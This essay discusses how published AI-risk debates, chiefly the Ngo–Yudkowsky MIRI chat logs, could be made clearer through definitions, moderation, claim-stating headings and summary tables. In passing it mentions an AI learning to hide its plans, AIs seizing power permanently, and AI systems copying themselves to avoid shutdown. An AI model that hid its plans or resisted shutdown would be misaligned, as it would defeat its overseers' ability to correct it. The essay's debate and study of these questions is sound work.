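If Ngo had tried to write a page setting out his position the day before his first session with Yudkowsky, he would probably have noticed a gap in it. Much of their argument depended on whether a fairly safe AI could perform a pivotal act. Nearly three hours in, Ngo mentioned that his intuitions about such acts were "not very specific", and at the end he said that he should think more about which ones he would be willing to defend.

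The page each speaker writes beforehand to state their position has to be short, because Ngo's later written case was long and Rice had to look for its conclusion. Writing the page also takes each speaker an hour or two, which a busy person may not have. It can commit a speaker to a position too early, since Ngo was partly using the conversation to work out what he thought.

Each speaker could add a list of the terms he expected to use, with definitions. Tsvi and Demski had no such lists, and well into their debate they had to argue about what "AGI" meant. Demski wanted it to mean the fairly general systems of 2025, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to mean the really dangerous kind. Tsvi objected that half of their dispute was about whether the 2025 systems were general at all. They settled on calling current systems "LP25", short for the learning programs of 2025. Two lists would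 have shown their different uses of "AGI" on the first day.

One drawback of agreeing on a definition beforehand is that it can exclude outcomes some readers consider catastrophic. Rosenberg and colleagues consulted people worried about AI and then defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A reader, Ryan, replied that this covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. He thought AIs could take power permanently while the economy grew and plenty of people stayed alive. The organisers had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find a satisfactory test for it. Still, their definition was clear enough for Ryan to say exactly what it left out, which readers of the logs could rarely do with "agentic".

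### During the talk

The speakers could have kept one question open at a time. Yudkowsky suggested something close to this at 14:08 on 5 September, when he proposed focusing on one line of discussion "for publishability reasons", and Ngo agreed. Keeping to one question would have helped the readers who disliked the jumps between topics, and Cotra might not have had to paste in her question again after 45 minutes.

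Tsvi and Demski's exchange shows how quickly a discussion can branch without such a rule. Each answered the other's last message piece by piece, so one reply could cover half a dozen subjects under separate headings. At one point Tsvi admitted he hadn't finished reading what Demski had written. In their closing remarks both complained bitterly about the threading, and Tsvi blamed the lack of good software.

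A strict rule against digressions would have kept some of the best material out of the logs. Yudkowsky's long account of how an AI might learn to hide its plans grew out of a point that Tallinn had labelled not very important. A moderator could instead keep a visible list of postponed questions, so that participants could put off a digression without losing it.

The speakers could have restated each other's points and waited for confirmation before moving on. People on LessWrong use a demanding standard for this called the ideological Turing test, which a speaker passes by stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent's allies would take the speaker for one of them.

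Ngo and Yudkowsky tried an informal version that afternoon, and it produced one of the clearest passages in their log. At 13:07 Yudkowsky asked Ngo to predict why he considered solving scientific problems much more dangerous than proving theorems. Ngo guessed that people would have to understand and judge the answers, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky said this was one factor. Ngo then suggested real-world knowledge, which Yudkowsky rephrased as making up hypotheses about the real world. Yudkowsky added a third factor himself, that an AI designing experiments has to plan. By 13:11 the log contained all three reasons, and readers could see that Ngo understood the first two.

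That took four minutes. Restating a whole position takes much longer. Ngo spent two days getting one sentence about Yudkowsky's view right. Restating a position also doesn't bring people closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their two groups could summarise each other's arguments well but still hardly changed their minds. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to settle a dispute, but it matters less to readers who only want to know what the dispute is.

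A restatement can also sound right but miss something important. One reader of that project noticed that the worried group's summary of its own view began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, while the sceptics' summary of the same view left this out. Similarly, Demski retold an argument that someone named Mateusz had made during a call, and Mateusz explained in the comments that he had meant something different. If Demski had shown him the paragraph before publishing it, readers would have got the right version.

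### A stronger moderator

Rice wanted Soares to make the speakers stick to a topic. During the break on the first day, Soares proposed a crux but asked Ngo and Yudkowsky not to get side-tracked answering him. Ngo answered anyway, three minutes later. Yudkowsky's next message was about his work with Cotra, so readers didn't learn whether he accepted the crux. A moderator with more authority would have asked him again. Soares opened the second day by saying that he would again mostly stay out of the way.

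Soares worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI and largely shared his view. If Soares had cut short one of Ngo's lines of questioning, readers could reasonably have wondered whether it was a digression or a good objection. A moderator with the power to do that needs the trust of both sides and enough knowledge to tell the difference, and few people have both.

Nicholas Carlini played a similar role for Kapoor and colleagues. He talked to members of both teams, brought them together and wrote the first draft of their essay. The others then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. They could correct his mistakes before readers saw them, which is much harder when a moderator interrupts a live chat.

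### After the talk

Editors could have regrouped the messages by question, so that readers could find everything about pivotal acts, for example, in one place, and published the raw log alongside. This change would take the most work of those listed here. It would also break up the original order of the conversation, and outsiders in the transcript experiment understood more when they read in that order. Each regrouped message would therefore need a link to its place in the log.

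The editors could have given every message its own timestamp with almost no effort. They could still have moved messages that crossed, but readers could have used the timestamps to reconstruct the original order.

Headings could have stated claims. In the section "Capability dials", Yudkowsky says he mostly expects less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would destroy the world if someone turned up its capabilities. The heading "Yudkowsky mostly expects a gap of less than five years" would have shown readers why the section matters.

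Kapoor and colleagues use eleven headings of this kind, such as "AI alignment is unsolved", and you can learn most of what they agree on from the headings alone. They don't need to name who holds each claim, because they all accept it. A heading in the logs would need the speaker's name, or readers might take the claim for MIRI's own view. It would also have to leave room for doubt, since Yudkowsky said reality might surprise him here. Tsvi and Demski's debate has headings like "Magenta Frontier" and "Rapid disemhorsepowerment", which are even less helpful than "Chess and Evergrande".

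Definitions in the margin would have helped the people who asked what "consequentialist" meant. Under their first heading, Kapoor and colleagues define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans. They explain that different meanings of the term had caused substantial confusion. An editor of the logs would have to attribute each definition to a speaker and write the definitions last.

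Finally, each log could have ended with a list of what the speakers had agreed on, what they still disputed and what they had dropped. Listing the dropped questions would have been most useful, because readers can otherwise wait a long time for an answer. On 5 September Yudkowsky said he saw basic structural reasons why it would be much easier to train an AI to want paperclips than to want to obey. Ngo asked what they were. The discussion turned to rule books and bureaucracies, and at the end of the session Yudkowsky suggested resuming with the original question. When they met again on 8 September, they started with something else at Ngo's suggestion.

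The speakers would have to approve such a list, and they might disagree about its entries too. But they often agreed on small points in chat without much trouble, and any entry they couldn't agree on could be listed as disputed.

### Twelve minutes as a list of claims

Ngo and Yudkowsky's exchange from 11:52 to 12:04 on 5 September, about 550 words in eight messages, shows what such a list could look like. Yudkowsky uses "the village idiot" and "Einstein" for the bottom and top of the human range, and the ABC conjecture is a famous claim about whole numbers.

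| Claim | Made by | Status at 12:04 |
|---|---|---|
| AIs can get well beyond human intelligence before they need the "deep patterns" that make them pursue goals in the world | Ngo | Disputed: Yudkowsky is already more worried at Einstein's level |
| Such AIs could help to solve alignment before anyone builds one that decides to take over | Ngo | Disputed: Yudkowsky thinks this has little in common with proving a theorem without deep thought |
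| An AI that memorises many shallow patterns might prove the ABC conjecture | Yudkowsky | Unanswered: Ngo says he has a different AI in mind |
| An AI could understand mathematics, and perhaps other sciences, more deeply than people do, but nothing else | Ngo | Unanswered |
| People want to take over the world *only* because it resembles things they evolved to do | Nobody | Agreed to be false |
| People want to take over the world *mainly* because it resembles things they evolved to do | Ngo | Unanswered |
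| Removing five reasons for failure doesn't help much if two harder ones remain | Yudkowsky | Unanswered |
| An AI at human level or noticeably above, not shaped by anything like taking over, could answer questions fairly safely | Ngo | Agreed for a village idiot trained only on subjects like mathematics ("probably"); disputed for an Einstein |

Half of the claims got no direct reply in those twelve minutes, and the only complete agreement was about a claim neither of them had made. Ngo wrote "mainly" at 11:52. Yudkowsky objected to "only" at 12:00, and a minute later Ngo agreed that "only" would be wrong. They hadn't discussed what Ngo actually claimed, although the point looks settled in the chat.

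Yudkowsky came close to answering it three days later, in a comment on Ngo's summary. Tallinn had suggested that differences between men and women might be evidence about how evolution shaped people to seek power. Yudkowsky replied that men may try to take over the world for "nonsmart reasons", but that sufficiently smart men and women follow the same reasoning. So he seems to think that intelligence can lead people to seek power without the evolved drive. An editor could put this comment next to Ngo's claim and note that Yudkowsky was replying to Tallinn.

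The table also makes it easier to see where Yudkowsky agreed with something Ngo hadn't said. Yudkowsky introduced the ABC conjecture as "the part that I agree with", but Ngo hadn't proposed an AI that proves things by memorising shallow patterns. Ngo was thinking of one with a deeper understanding than ours, and said so a minute later.

This version omits some of the conversation. In the log, the proof saves the world because aliens have promised to trade an aligned superintelligence for it. This shows how contrived Yudkowsky thinks a situation has to be before a theorem-prover is enough. The table also doesn't show that Yudkowsky may have been typing his 12:00 message before Ngo's correction arrived.

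Two of the entries are partly guesswork. The word "disputed" is an inference from Yudkowsky's remark that he has "more concern" about an Einstein. He never tells Ngo that Ngo is wrong about how far AIs can get beyond human intelligence. Ngo and Yudkowsky could have confirmed or corrected both entries in a couple of minutes at the time.

At this level of detail, the whole series would produce about 2,900 claims, too many to expect anyone to read. An editor would have to select the important ones, and Yudkowsky thought his summarisers had done this badly. Each speaker could instead choose the ten claims of his own that he considers most important.

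### How readers took the later formats

Tsvi and Demski used several of these devices, including opening statements, headings and closing remarks. Tsvi also numbered the steps of his argument and asked which ones Demski rejected. Demski began with a probability of roughly 50 percent that a self-improving general intelligence would arrive by about 2030, and ended at about 30 percent. A reader who skips to the last part can learn about this change and see which claims Tsvi still wanted justified. Tsvi wrote there that he couldn't pass an ideological Turing test for Demski's view, even after a recorded call and weeks of written exchange.

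One commenter on a different discussion, which had opening and closing statements, called it valuable but hadn't read everything, because it "eventually seems to cycle and become unproductive". Another found it really interesting. Readers of the MIRI logs were divided in much the same way, so opening and closing statements don't make up for a discussion that keeps branching in between.

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a far more structured exchange. Their 22 participants, half sceptical and half worried about AI risk, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, with help from moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, which suggests a total of about 1,200 hours. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 percent. At the end, the figures were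 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4.

The project did make the disagreement clear. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they differed over what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived.

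Participants also looked for cruxes that events would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Christiano and Yudkowsky had spent hours looking for something to bet on, and the people in this project, who had far more time and a more systematic method, found that near-term events would settle very little.

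Many of the comments under the results were about definitions and how much it mattered that the sceptics hadn't changed their views. One reader thought the organisers had misdescribed the main difference between the groups. That reader cited the groups' own summaries as a better account, but readers of the logs had no such summaries.

The essay by Kapoor and colleagues was probably the easiest of the three to follow. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where some of the authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Most of the numbered points start with what everyone accepts, then explain what they still dispute. For example, all of them expect AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests soon. One team thinks such scores show little about whether AI can do the underlying jobs, while the other accepts there is a gap between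 scores and ability to do the jobs but thinks it is smaller.

One reader of the essay summarized the core disagreement in two lines. One team thinks progress depends mainly on how capable AI is, while the other thinks it depends on contact with the real world, such as feedback from use and the time people need to adopt a technology. The reader then asked each side what evidence from the next two or three years would change its mind. Readers of the takeoff log had struggled to identify the disagreement this clearly. However, the essay is about common ground and leaves out most of the arguments, so it explains less well than the logs why either team believes what it does.

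These formats also involved different subjects and speakers, so the comparison is rough. Their participants had more time than Ngo and Yudkowsky had in chat, which must have accounted for some of the extra clarity.

### Leaving it to the reader's AI

Readers can now ask an AI system for a summary of a log, a glossary or a table like the one above. This removes much of the difficulty with length, vocabulary and layout. They can also ask who was answering whom at 11:32, or whether anyone answered Cotra.

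An AI summarizing the log can point out that Yudkowsky never replied to Ngo's "mainly", but it would have to guess what he would have said. It may also fill the gap from his later writings, and the reader may then believe he gave Ngo that answer in 2021. If each reader has a private summary, two people arguing in the comments may have read different accounts of the same log.

The speakers can correct an AI's draft before anyone relies on it. When Tsvi couldn't follow why Demski's forecast fell so sharply after 2030, he asked for an explanation fit for an eight-year-old. Demski had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write one, then edited it slightly. The explanation compared AI progress to a rocket that gets ten times more fuel at each stage. Around 2030 the money and electricity for more fuel run out, and if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, people also have reason to doubt the rocket's design.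 Demski endorsed this with some caveats, so readers know it describes his view.

AI can also help while a dispute is still going on. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes an AI-assisted adversarial collaboration, a project in which opposing scientists design decisive tests together.

An AI would have reduced MIRI's editing work more than it would have changed the editorial choices. It could have drafted the definitions, headings and closing list from each raw log within minutes, and Ngo and Yudkowsky could then have corrected them while they still remembered what they had meant.
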